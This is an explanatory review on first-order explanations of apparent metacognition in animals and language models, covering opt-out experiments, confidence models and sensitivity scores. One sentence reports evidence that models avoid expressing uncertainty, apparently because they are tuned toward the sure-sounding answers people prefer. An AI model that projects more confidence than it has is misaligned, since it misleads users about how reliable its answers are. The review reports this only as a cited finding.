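# First-order explanations of apparent metacognition in language models

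## Background: metacognition, opt-out tests and how a language model answers

When an experimenter lets them skip tests, some animals mostly skip the ones they would have failed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can behave similarly. When allowed to pass, they reply "I don't know" to some questions, and these tend to be hard ones. A person who did this would probably say they knew that they didn't know the answer. This explanation is less clearly right for a dolphin, a rat or a language model, because simpler processes could also lead them to skip hard items. An animal may have learned that tones in a certain range tend to lead to bad outcomes. A model may have learned from its training text that people usually answer questions about obscure dates with "I don't know".

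Metacognition, the capacity in dispute, is cognition about one's own cognition, such as judging whether one knows an answer. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, trace the term to the psychologist John Flavell and note that researchers still argue over what separates a metacognitive process from an ordinary cognitive one. Much of the field uses a two-level framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed in 1990. The object level does ordinary cognitive work, such as hearing a tone, retrieving a name or solving a sum. The meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens called the flow of information from the object level to the meta level monitoring, and the flow of instructions back to the object level control. For example, a student is monitoring when she senses that the definitions in a chapter have not stuck, and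 exercising control when she goes back to reread them.

When a subject skips a hard test, an observer can see what looks like metacognitive control but has to infer the monitoring behind it. A first-order explanation accounts for the same behaviour through representations of the world or responses to stimuli, without assuming that the subject represents its own cognitive state.

### The opt-out task

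Psychologists can ask people about their own thinking. For animals, they devised the opt-out task, in which the subject may decline a trial, usually for a small sure reward or to avoid a penalty. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets out what such a test needs. It needs a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score and that the subject performs better on some trials than on others. It also needs a second behaviour that could regulate the first, such as skipping, and the experimenter must check that this second behaviour correlates with performance on the first. Hampton adds that several quite different mechanisms could meet these requirements.

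J. David Smith and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind on an animal in 1995, using a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua. On each trial Natua heard a tone and pressed one of two paddles. The left paddle was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz, and the right paddle was correct for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A correct press earned a fish, and an error usually brought a timeout. The closer a lower tone was to 2,100 Hz, the harder the trial. Once Natua had learned the discrimination, the experimenters added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. Pressing it earned nothing directly, but the easy trial almost guaranteed a fish.

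Natua rarely used the third paddle on the easy low tones and used it more often as the pitch approached 2,100 Hz. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that the dolphin used it most at tones 14 Hz below the target, a gap of about an eighth of a semitone and close to the smallest difference it could detect. Human listeners in the same task produced nearly the same curve. On easy trials Natua swam at the paddles fast enough for the bow wave to soak the electronics, while on hard ones it slowed and wavered. The wavering followed the same curve as the use of the third paddle.

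The dolphin may have felt unsure on the hard trials, or it may have learned to avoid the tones used in them. As Smith and colleagues point out, those tones fell in a narrow band and had led to timeouts before. A memory test avoids much of this problem because the same picture can be easy on one trial and hard on the next, depending on how much of it the animal still remembers.

Hampton ran such a test with rhesus monkeys in 2001. Each day the monkeys worked with a new set of four clip-art images. A monkey saw one of them, the sample, and then waited through a delay, which ranged from 12.5 to 200 seconds in the published data. After the delay, but before the test images appeared, the monkey could choose to take or decline the memory test on two-thirds of trials. On the other third, it could only take the test. In the test, the monkey had to touch the sample among the distracters. A correct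 touch earned a peanut, which the monkeys liked, and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned an ordinary primate pellet.

The monkeys declined more often after long delays, and they were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. Hampton then tried trials with no sample to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined. A habit tied to particular pictures would be hard to reconcile with this transfer to a new situation. According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, the design became the gold standard for work on animals.

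Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the opt-out test for rats. In each trial, a rat heard a burst of noise and had to classify its length. Four durations, from 2 to 3.62 seconds, counted as short, and four, from 4.42 to 8 seconds, counted as long, so those near the middle were the hardest to classify. Then one or two small openings lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one, two levers came out, one for "short" and one for "long". If it poked its nose into the other, which was lit only on some trials, the trial ended without a test. The rat got six pellets for pressing the correct lever, none for pressing the wrong one, and three for declining the test.

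The rats declined more often near the middle durations. Their accuracy fell as the durations got harder to classify, and it fell further when they had to take the test. Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer. However, a rat that guesses between two levers earns three pellets on average, the same number it gets for declining. Unless its accuracy dropped below one half, declining made its reward certain but no larger on average, so how often a rat declined must have depended partly on how much it preferred a certain reward.

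### Two criteria and the reasoning behind them

These later experiments aimed to meet a standard that came from a study of pigeons. Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth (1999) had pigeons peck a sample, wait, and then find it among three comparison stimuli. According to *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019), a correct peck earned six pellets, an error led to a timeout, and escaping the test earned three pellets. A bird that had forgotten the sample therefore gained by escaping, since a guess among three stimuli earned two pellets on average. The pigeons often used the escape option on long-delay trials when it appeared with the comparison stimuli, but failed to use it when it appeared before them. This is one reason Hampton, and then Foote and Crystal, put the choice before the test.

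Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, state the standard that grew out of this study as two criteria:

1. The subject declines more often as the task gets harder.
2. The subject is more accurate on trials it chose to take than on trials it was forced to take, and this difference grows as the task gets harder.

The difference in the second criterion is the chosen-forced advantage. A little algebra shows why researchers gave it so much weight. Take trials of one fixed difficulty, say a delay of 100 seconds. Let *d* be the share of them that the animal declines when it can. Let *C* be its accuracy on the trials it takes, and *D* the accuracy it would have had on the ones it declines. Forced trials contain both sorts, so accuracy on them is

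*F* = (1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × *D*

and the chosen-forced advantage is therefore

*C* − *F* = *d* × (*C* − *D*).

Suppose a monkey remembers the sample on half of these trials and scores 90% on them. On the other half it has forgotten the sample, so it guesses among four images and scores 25%. Its forced accuracy is then 57.5%. If it declines exactly the trials on which it has forgotten, its chosen accuracy is 90%, an advantage of 32.5 points. Suppose instead that it has only learned that it does worse after long delays, and so declines half of the long-delay trials regardless of what it remembers. *C* and *D* are then equal, and the advantage is zero.

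So the first criterion alone is weak, because any animal that can tell a long delay from a short one, or a middling noise from an extreme one, could meet it. The second seemed to require more, because the animal has to sort trials that look the same from outside, and the obvious thing to sort them by is its own memory. The advantage should also grow with difficulty, because on easy trials the animal has little reason to decline, so *d* is close to zero and the advantage vanishes. The argument assumes that removing the choice leaves performance unchanged. If an animal performs worse because the missing decline option upsets it, it would show an advantage for that reason alone.

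The algebra requires only that something that varies with accuracy also drives the animal's decision to decline. The animal need not represent its memory *as* its memory. In 2008, Smith and colleagues built a simple model that meets both criteria without metacognition, and Crystal and Foote accepted that it accounts for the results from their own rats. Opinion is more favorable to metacognition in primates. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, though they grant that none of the usual test designs entirely rules out other explanations.

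### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Every sentence a model writes is produced this way, including statements of uncertainty such as "I am not sure about this."

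Multiple-choice questions make the probabilities easy to use. Suppose a model reads a question with options A to D and gives the four letters logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Over these four letters alone, the softmax gives A about 81%, B 11%, and C and D 4% each. We can use the 81% as a measure of confidence, or summarise the distribution by its entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options. Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options share it equally. In this example it is about 0.97 bits.

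Low entropy means high output consistency, with the model's probabilities concentrated on one answer. That answer may still be wrong. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct, so in the example it stays at 0.97 bits even if the correct option is D. A researcher can calculate the entropy of any set of probabilities, so being able to calculate it doesn't show that anything in the model responds to it.

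A language model consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token, each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of numbers representing the model's internal activations at that point. The logits are computed from the last layer's hidden state. To find out what information the earlier hidden states contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. For example, they might run a model on several thousand questions, save the hidden state at the last token of each question, label it by whether the model went on to answer correctly, and train the probe to predict that label. If the probe then does well on new questions, the hidden states contain information about whether the model will answer correctly. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the information is about the model's own grasp of the answer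 or just the kind of question.

### Abstaining, delegating and stating a confidence

A model that abstains does what Hampton's monkeys did when they declined the test and settled for the pellet. The researcher can tell the model that a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A prompt that demands an answer corresponds to the forced trial. A model can also delegate, handing a question to a stronger system or a person in exchange for some penalty, much as monkeys in other experiments could ask for hints. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) taught monkeys to touch photographs in a fixed order and let them ask which one came next. Iwasaki and colleagues report that monkeys who used hints received a banana pellet at the end of the list instead of the M&M they earned for succeeding unaided. The monkeys asked more often on lists they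 had not yet learned. In another part of the same work, monkeys staked a large or small number of tokens on an answer they had just given, before learning whether it was right. These bets are roughly the animal equivalent of a model saying "I'm 70% sure."

There are two main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls them explicit and implicit. The explicit way is to ask the model to state a percentage. The implicit way is to use its token probabilities. These can be the probabilities of the answer options or, for open questions, the model can answer first and then be asked whether its answer is true, with confidence measured by how much probability it gives to "true" as against "false". Steyvers and Peters liken the implicit measures to indirect evidence from animals,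 such as rats that wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly. The explicit and implicit figures can differ for the same question.

One can judge either figure by its calibration or its sensitivity. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. It is sensitive if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Opting out well depends mainly on sensitivity. A model whose confidence is always twenty points too high can still skip the questions it should if the cutoff is also raised by twenty points.

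Machines that decline to answer when unsure existed before language models. When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, it rated its confidence in its answers and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* compares this skill to human self-knowledge. Watson's engineers built that step deliberately, but nobody writes a corresponding step into an ordinary language model. If a model has one, it came from training, and researchers have to look for it.

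The training text is the biggest problem for the comparison with animals. A dolphin learns to use the third paddle from fish and timeouts, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of text by people who admit ignorance, hedge and boast. It can learn from this which kinds of question get which kinds of reply, without using any information about itself. Later training also affects its replies. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models avoid expressing uncertainty, possibly because developers tune them towards answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers that sound sure.

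Tests of language models have an advantage over tests of animals because models can be instructed in words. Monkeys and rats need long training before an experiment can begin, and during it they are rewarded for the response that is supposed to reveal their uncertainty. A model can follow a payoff rule it has just read, with no history of reward for declining in that task. However, the wording becomes part of the stimulus, so a change of phrasing may shift how often the model abstains even when its knowledge stays the same.

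Finally, experimenters have far better access to a model than to an animal. They can ask it the same question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without, and the first attempt doesn't affect the second unless they include it in the prompt. They can therefore measure *D*, the accuracy on declined trials, question by question, whereas with an animal they can only estimate it from averages. The comparison is imperfect because the option to abstain adds text to the prompt, which can alter the hidden states. Researchers can also record all of these hidden states, train probes on them, and overwrite them during a computation to see whether the model's answer or stated confidence changes.

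## What "first-order" and "second-order" mean

Researchers call a process "second-order" for any of three reasons: it represents one of the subject's own cognitive states, it works out a confidence separately from the decision that the confidence concerns, or it uses information that only the subject has. A system can have one of these properties without the others, so it matters which of them an experiment tests. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition in research on language models. Some of the studies they cover use the term for an ability to judge one's competence from internal representations, while others use it for changing strategy when the task changes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes another group of studies, which define metacognition as privileged access to information about oneself.

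### What a state is about

In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) classify a state by its content and call it higher-order if it represents another state. The thought "the left-hand line is longer" is first-order because it is about a line, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order because it is about the thinker's uncertainty. A person can hesitate between two answers, and so be uncertain, without thinking about their uncertainty.

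Crystal and Foote draw a similar line between primary and secondary representations. A picture on a memory test produces a primary representation, which may be enough for an animal to judge the picture familiar. A secondary representation operates on the primary one. They add that a state does not count just because it is internal. A rat that learns to press a lever when hungry is responding to an internal state, but hunger is physiological, not cognitive.

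"Operates on" is imprecise, and much of the argument is about how to define it. Carruthers's *Two Concepts of Metacognition* distinguishes processes that are "above" others in a chain of control from processes that are "about" others. Attention is above perception. When someone looks for a friend's red coat in a crowd, attention favours red things, which changes what the person sees. But the search is for a red coat, and nothing in it represents the person's seeing.

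Carruthers and Williams make the same point about monitoring. Part of the attention system checks sights, sounds and memories that a person is currently ignoring, and draws attention to any that seem relevant. It can draw attention to a crash in the next room because crashes matter, without having to represent that the person hears the crash. Monitoring and control, the two flows in Nelson and Narens's framework, can therefore both occur without any representation of a mental state. Their framework is metacognitive in this sense because it also requires the meta level to hold a model of the object level.

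### Where the confidence comes from

Decision neuroscientists mostly use the two terms for kinds of computation. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) set out the framework that much of this work now follows. Suppose a subject has to say whether some dots are moving left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = 1). The subject receives a noisy internal signal, *X*act, centred on the true value of *d*, and answers "right" if the signal is above zero. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, and the subject computes it from a signal called *X*conf. Fleming and Daw compare three models that differ in how the two signals are related.

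In the first-order model they are the same signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(right | *X*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*X*)).

A signal of 0.2 makes the subject answer "right" with 60% confidence. In this model, confidence can never fall below 50%, because any signal that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left", and the subject therefore cannot detect its own errors.

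In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer, and *X*conf is the sum of the old signal and the new one. If the new sample is −1.2, the sum is −1.0, and the formula gives only a 12% chance that "right" was correct. The subject has changed its mind just by looking at the dots for longer.

The second-order model has two correlated signals, each with its own noise. The part of the system that rates confidence has access to *X*conf and the subject's answer, but has to infer *X*act. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same calculation as judging somebody else's answer. Suppose a friend watches the same dots and has no idea which way they are moving, so her *X*conf is zero. She knows that the subject answers 84% of such trials correctly, and she hears him say the dots are moving right. If the noise in their two signals is independent, she should be 84% confident in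 his answer, whereas a first-order observer with a signal of zero would be 50% confident. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the corresponding figure for the second-order model is about 70%.

In this model, the answer itself is evidence, so confidence should separate right from wrong answers better when people rate it after answering than before. Fleming and Daw later came across an anagram experiment that had found this. Confidence also tends to rise on correct trials and fall on errors as the evidence gets stronger, but all three models produce this well-known pattern, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

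*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the contrast to language models. On a first-order account, a stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that determined the answer. On a second-order account, it also draws on other information about the answer's quality. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calls its results consistent with a second-order interpretation in Fleming and Daw's sense.

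That sense doesn't determine what the resulting state is about. Fleming and Daw describe what an ideal observer would calculate, but a system could approximate the calculation with a learned rule that links signals and answers to success, without representing a decision-maker. Conversely, the simplest model has no separate evaluation, but its output is the probability that *the subject's own choice* was correct.

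Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, distinguishes two frames of reference. Uncertainty about the direction of the dots is world-centred, and confidence in one's own answer is self-centred. World-centred uncertainty can inform self-centred confidence, but a subject may also act on it directly. Fleming gives the example of an experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, who recorded neurons in monkeys judging motion. The monkeys tended to opt out when the activity favouring either direction was moderate, even when the stimulus was held constant. Fleming classes this activity as world-centred and calls the opt-out task ambiguous, because an animal could solve it with either kind of uncertainty.

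### Who has the information

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching how they behave. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that it matters for language models because a model's report about itself may depend on its internal states, or only on evidence that anyone could use. Its example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Later tests found that the model's reports followed the sentence's style rather than the actual setting. A different model, shown the same prompt and sentence, could also infer the temperature.

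Whether information is private depends on the observer. Token probabilities are hidden from a user who sees only the text, but not from an engineer who can print them out. Private information is also common inside a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that every computation in a model runs over its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its hidden states, but nobody would say it is introspecting on its representation of the review. The paper therefore treats privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. It also requires one representation to be about another, not merely to vary with it.

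### Cases that separate the three

Suppose a programmer adds a few lines of code to a language model that calculate the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options and print "I am not sure" if it is above 0.9 bits. The code uses the same probabilities that selected the answer, which a user who sees only the text does not have. The printed words are about the model's state, but the code has only compared a number with a threshold. Singh and colleagues describe a similar rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes some limit. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring the state as such. They suggest that it lacks something like reflection, a feature of some programming languages. A reflective program can use the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on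 the descriptions. Someone with a broader theory of representation could reply that the entropy code does represent the model's uncertainty, because the programmer built it to track that.

Suppose a model is asked what year the Thirty Years' War ended and replies "Westphalia". A separate evaluator gives the answer a low score because Westphalia isn't a year. The evaluator has detected an error, which Fleming and Daw's first-order model cannot do. But it only compared the text of the question with the text of the answer, so it would work equally well on an answer from any other source.

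A student who keeps getting poor marks in history may conclude that she is bad at history. Her belief is about herself, but it comes from her marks rather than from whatever made her choose a particular answer. Her teacher can reach the same belief from the same marks. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes something similar in models trained to predict their own accuracy. The models learned how well they did on particular topics, much as an outside observer could. The paper calls this third-person metacognition and contrasts it with a first-person form, in which a model reads how concentrated its own beliefs are.

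| Case | Is it about the subject's own cognition? | Is it separate from the signal behind the decision? | Does it use information only the subject has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention controlling perception | No | It is a separate process, but gives no confidence | Yes, the subject's own percepts and memories |
| Code that reads a model's entropy | Disputed | No | Yes, compared with someone who sees only the text |
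| Evaluator that checks an answer against its question | No | Yes | No |
| Student who learns she is bad at history | Yes | Yes | No |

The standard animal test can rank the entropy-reading code above the student, even though she clearly has a belief about her own abilities. Suppose she skips half of the history questions because she is bad at history, but has no idea which of them she would get wrong. Among questions of equal difficulty, she will do no better on the ones she chooses to take than on a forced test, so she has no chosen-forced advantage. The code could have a large one. This is because the test measures whether a signal distinguishes one trial from another, not what the signal is about.

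### How much metacognition requires

The strictest view is that metacognition requires concepts of mental states. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, traces this view to Flavell's research on children. Developmental psychologists reasoned that children cannot access a mental state until they can represent it as a mental state, which they can do from about the age of five. Three-year-olds seemed to confirm this, since they could not reliably say what they knew and didn't know. On this view, an animal with no concept of knowledge cannot recognize that it doesn't know something.

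Many researchers who work with animals set a weaker requirement, and Carruthers and Williams see two ways to do so. An animal might monitor its own cognition nonconceptually, much as it perceives a colour for which it has no concept. Or it might have a thought about one of its own states without recognising what kind of state it is, like a walker who thinks "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape that is actually a bear. Carruthers and Williams accept both as possible forms of metacognition but insist that both still involve representation, just as the animal's perception represents the colour and the walker's thought represents the bear.

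The philosopher Proust argues for what she calls procedural metacognition, in which an agent monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without representing it conceptually. The monitoring relies on cues about how the activity is going, such as how long an answer takes to come or how many alternatives a question brings to mind. The agent learns from experience which cues tend to precede success. The cues work unconsciously but produce a conscious feeling, such as uncertainty, which guides the decision to answer or decline. Proust contrasts this with conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs and theories about oneself, such as the history student's belief.

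Some of Proust's evidence comes from children who cannot yet describe their own knowledge. Markus Paulus and colleagues taught three-and-a-half-year-olds pairs of animals and objects, tested their memory, and showed them a row of five smiley faces as a confidence scale. The children's explicit ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

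In another experiment, Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, had infants of 12 and 18 months point to one. How long the infants then searched the chosen box depended on both the delay and whether they had pointed correctly. Proust takes this as evidence against a simple effect of memory strength, which she thinks should depend only on the delay. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and a stronger memory would lead to both more accurate pointing and longer searching.

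Carruthers and Williams reply that monitoring or controlling a process does not amount to representing it. In a brief discussion of Hampton's memory test, they argue that a monkey that still has the picture in mind expects to do well and takes the test, while one that has lost it finds declining more attractive. The monkey needs a memory to succeed, but it doesn't need to monitor that memory. They also deny that this is an implicit kind of metacognition, because behaving differently with and without a memory is just what having or lacking one amounts to. In their view, feelings of uncertainty in such tasks are appraisals of risk, directed at actions and their likely outcomes.

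Proust agrees with Carruthers that feelings do not metarepresent cognitive states, and says everybody should. The remaining dispute is whether feelings track how well one's own thinking is going, as Proust holds, or what is likely to happen in the world.

Carruthers also objects that procedural metacognition is defined too broadly. If monitoring and predicting are enough, then the systems that control movement would qualify. Proust answers that metacognition controls activities with an informational goal, such as remembering or searching, through conscious feelings that the agent can follow or ignore. An animal at the edge of a stream normally considers whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough to jump. This answer narrows the term, but it would be hard to apply to a language model because there is no accepted test of whether a model has conscious feelings.

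The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of result. Nicholson and colleagues (2019) gave adults with and without autism an opt-out task like those used with monkeys, and another task that asked for explicit confidence judgments. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and the autistic adults did worse than the others only on the explicit task. Proust finds similar dissociations in children and takes them as support for two forms of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the opt-out task probably doesn't measure metacognition, though they admit that two unrelated capacities would also fit the data. If metacognition means cognition about one's own cognition, procedural metacognition qualifies only if its monitoring signal represents the process it monitors, which a dissociation between tasks cannot show.

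### What sensitivity scores measure

Many studies score metacognition by its sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) lists one such score, AUROC2, among its "second-order outcomes" and diagnostic accuracy among its "first-order outcomes". Here "second-order" means only that the score concerns confidence in an answer, not the answer itself. AUROC2 is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence is always higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

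Such measures correct some misleading impressions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its actual success on 91% of questions. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96% of the answers, so the match was bound to be high. Going by the published figures, it said "yes" for about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. Park and colleagues convert these two rates to standard scores and subtract the second from the first, which gives a sensitivity of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers matched its success less often, on 82% of questions, but its sensitivity was higher, at 0.95.

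They also warn that a subject can improve its apparent metacognition by reporting low confidence whenever a question looks hard, whether or not it knows the answer. Correcting for a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't remove this problem, because subjects do make more errors on questions that look hard.

Sensitivity tends to rise with performance, because a subject with better evidence about the answer also has better evidence about whether its answer is right. Psychologists also correct for this, using a measure called meta-*d*′. The ordinary *d*′ measures how well a subject can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision.

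That ideal observer is first-order because it takes its confidence directly from the decision signal, so a subject can score 1 without any separate evaluation. A ratio above 1 suggests that confidence drew on extra evidence, but Fleming and Daw show that this may only be more evidence about the stimulus. A ratio below 1 is compatible with a separate evaluator whose own signal is noisy.

Meta-*d*′ also requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" does not offer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore uses a measure from information theory:

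information that confidence carries about correctness ÷ entropy of correctness.

The score is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether answers are right, and higher the more informative it is. Cacioli measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and tested four small open models on 224,000 trials. On the trivia questions, the scores ran from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. In earlier versions of the paper, Cacioli reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences.

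The scores have practical value. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base Llama model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. Across all four models, those with higher scores gained more. But Cacioli calls log-probability a measure of fluency and defines metacognitive monitoring as how well an internal signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, "without requiring a distinct second-order system".

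No score of this kind can reveal such a system. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, so that the entropy of correctness is 1 bit. It gives high confidence to half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and low confidence to the other half, of which 20% are right. Its score on Cacioli's measure is 0.28, whether it produced these ratings by reading the entropy of its own output, by sorting questions into famous and obscure topics, or by representing its own state of knowledge. The score is the same in each case because the calculation uses only the confidence ratings and whether each answer was right.

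## Recognising hard questions by their features

A subject can avoid hard trials by learning what they look or sound like. After being penalised for errors on certain stimuli, it stops answering when they appear. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility for their dolphin, Natua. After enough timeouts, pressing either of the ordinary paddles may have become slightly unpleasant whenever the tone was close to 2,100 Hz. Natua only had to tell the tones apart and be affected by the outcomes of earlier trials with each tone to produce the curve in the data.

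The explanation requires both a cue that marks the hard trials and feedback that ties this cue to bad outcomes. In many experiments the opt-out response also earns food, which could make it attractive for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Hampton's monkeys, for example, got a pellet for declining a test.

### Removing the cue, the reward and the feedback

Shields, Smith and Washburn tried to remove the cue in 1997. Their rhesus monkeys saw two rectangles filled with lit pixels and could judge whether the densities were the same or different, or opt out. The overall density varied from trial to trial, so no particular rectangle indicated a hard trial. The monkeys still opted out most when they could barely tell the densities apart, and their responses correlated with those of human participants at 0.98. However, a monkey can see how big the difference is, and it could have learned that small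 differences tend to end in timeouts.

In 2006, Michael Beran and colleagues removed the reward for opting out of a trial. Two monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number that was never shown. Opting out only brought the next trial, chosen at random, with no food, hint or guaranteed easy trial. The monkeys still opted out most on the numbers closest to the centre. Some associative theorists reply that skipping a trial is rewarding anyway because it avoids a timeout and so brings the next reward sooner. But Smith and colleagues point out that this is only true for an animal that skips the right trials, since one that always skipped would never be fed. The monkeys must therefore already be able to tell which trials are hard, though they could be doing so from a learned feature of the arrays.

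In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues made feedback nearly useless for learning about single stimuli. Their monkeys classified boxes of pixels as sparse or dense. The densities fell into 26 bins, and the lowest 13 counted as sparse. The monkeys received feedback only after each block of trials, with all the rewards for correct answers first and then all the timeouts for errors, so they could not match an outcome to the box that had led to it.

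One of the two monkeys still opted out adaptively. Its opt-outs centred on bin 9, where it switched from mostly answering "sparse" to mostly answering "dense". It declined bins 6 and 13 equally often, although when it chose to answer, it was right on 95% of trials in bin 6 and 24% in bin 13. If it had been avoiding the boxes it most often got wrong, it would have declined bin 13 far more often. It had put the boundary in the wrong place, so it treated bin 13 as fairly clearly dense and was usually wrong.

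Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, also changed the task. A monkey that had learned to sort boxes by density might next have to sort lines by length, or ellipses by how flat they were, again with deferred and rearranged feedback. Pixel density didn't help in some of the new tasks, but the monkeys still declined the hardest trials, as human participants did. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the opt-outs could come from a higher-level process that monitors decisions, though this process need not involve full self-awareness.

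### Le Pelley's simulation

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model with no representation of uncertainty reproduces the key findings of Couchman's experiment, along with several others that researchers had cited as evidence against associative accounts. Models of this kind assign a strength to each pairing of a stimulus with a response. Rewards raise the strength and penalties lower it, and the model is more likely to choose responses with greater strength.

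Deferred feedback seems to block this kind of learning, but an animal can learn about easy stimuli and generalise to hard ones. Le Pelley describes Couchman's result as showing that monkeys avoid the *most difficult* trials even when they have only seen those trials with deferred feedback, which does not rule out learning on easier trials. In the 2006 study, the successful monkey had short periods of immediate feedback on the sparsest and densest boxes whenever it started a new task.

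Suppose, as a toy example, that feedback on the easiest boxes gives "sparse" a strength of 1 at bin 1 and "dense" a strength of 1 at bin 26, and that each strength drops by 10% with every bin further away. Opting out has a constant strength of 0.35, and the animal chooses the strongest response. At bin 6, "sparse" has a strength of 0.59, so the animal chooses it. At bin 13, "sparse" has a strength of 0.28 and "dense" 0.25, so the animal opts out. It would decline bins 11 to 16 without ever having been penalised there.

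If the "dense" response generalises more widely than the "sparse" one, the point where the two are equally strong moves towards the sparse end. The opt-outs move with it, and the errors are concentrated between that point and the true boundary. The monkey in the 2006 study showed roughly this pattern. Its behaviour is therefore evidence against the idea that it kept a separate record of rewards for each bin, but not against the idea that it generalised from the easy bins. Couchman's change of task is more of a problem for associative accounts, because an animal learns nothing about lines of middling length from penalties for middling densities. But the animal could repeat this process with lines, provided it gets enough feedback to learn which response goes with long ones.

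The difference between species is harder to explain with associative models. Beran and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys the sparse-dense task in two versions. In one version, a third response earned food for boxes of medium density, and the capuchins used it accurately. In the other, the third response let them skip the trial, and they rarely used it, although the boxes were the same. The experimenters then removed the easiest trials and lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 correct trials. Five of the six capuchins still hardly ever skipped. Smith and colleagues argue that if skipping were only a learned response to medium-density boxes, these animals would have learned it.

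An associative theorist can answer that the "middle" response earned food and skipping did not. In the toy example, the strength of opting out would be close to zero for capuchins and higher for rhesus monkeys, which describes the difference between the species but doesn't explain it.

### The reply to the modellers

Smith mainly objects to what people infer when a model fits the data. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) fitted two models to about 3,000 trials from a macaque called Murph, who had classified boxes at 60 densities as sparse or dense and could also opt out. In the associative model, the tendency to answer weakened towards the error-prone middle of the scale, while the tendency to opt out stayed constant. In the "metacognitive" model, Murph monitored his uncertainty and opted out whenever a box seemed to fall between two confidence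 criteria. Each model predicted the proportion of trials on which Murph would give a certain response. On average, the associative model's predictions were off by 0.019 and the metacognitive model's by 0.014.

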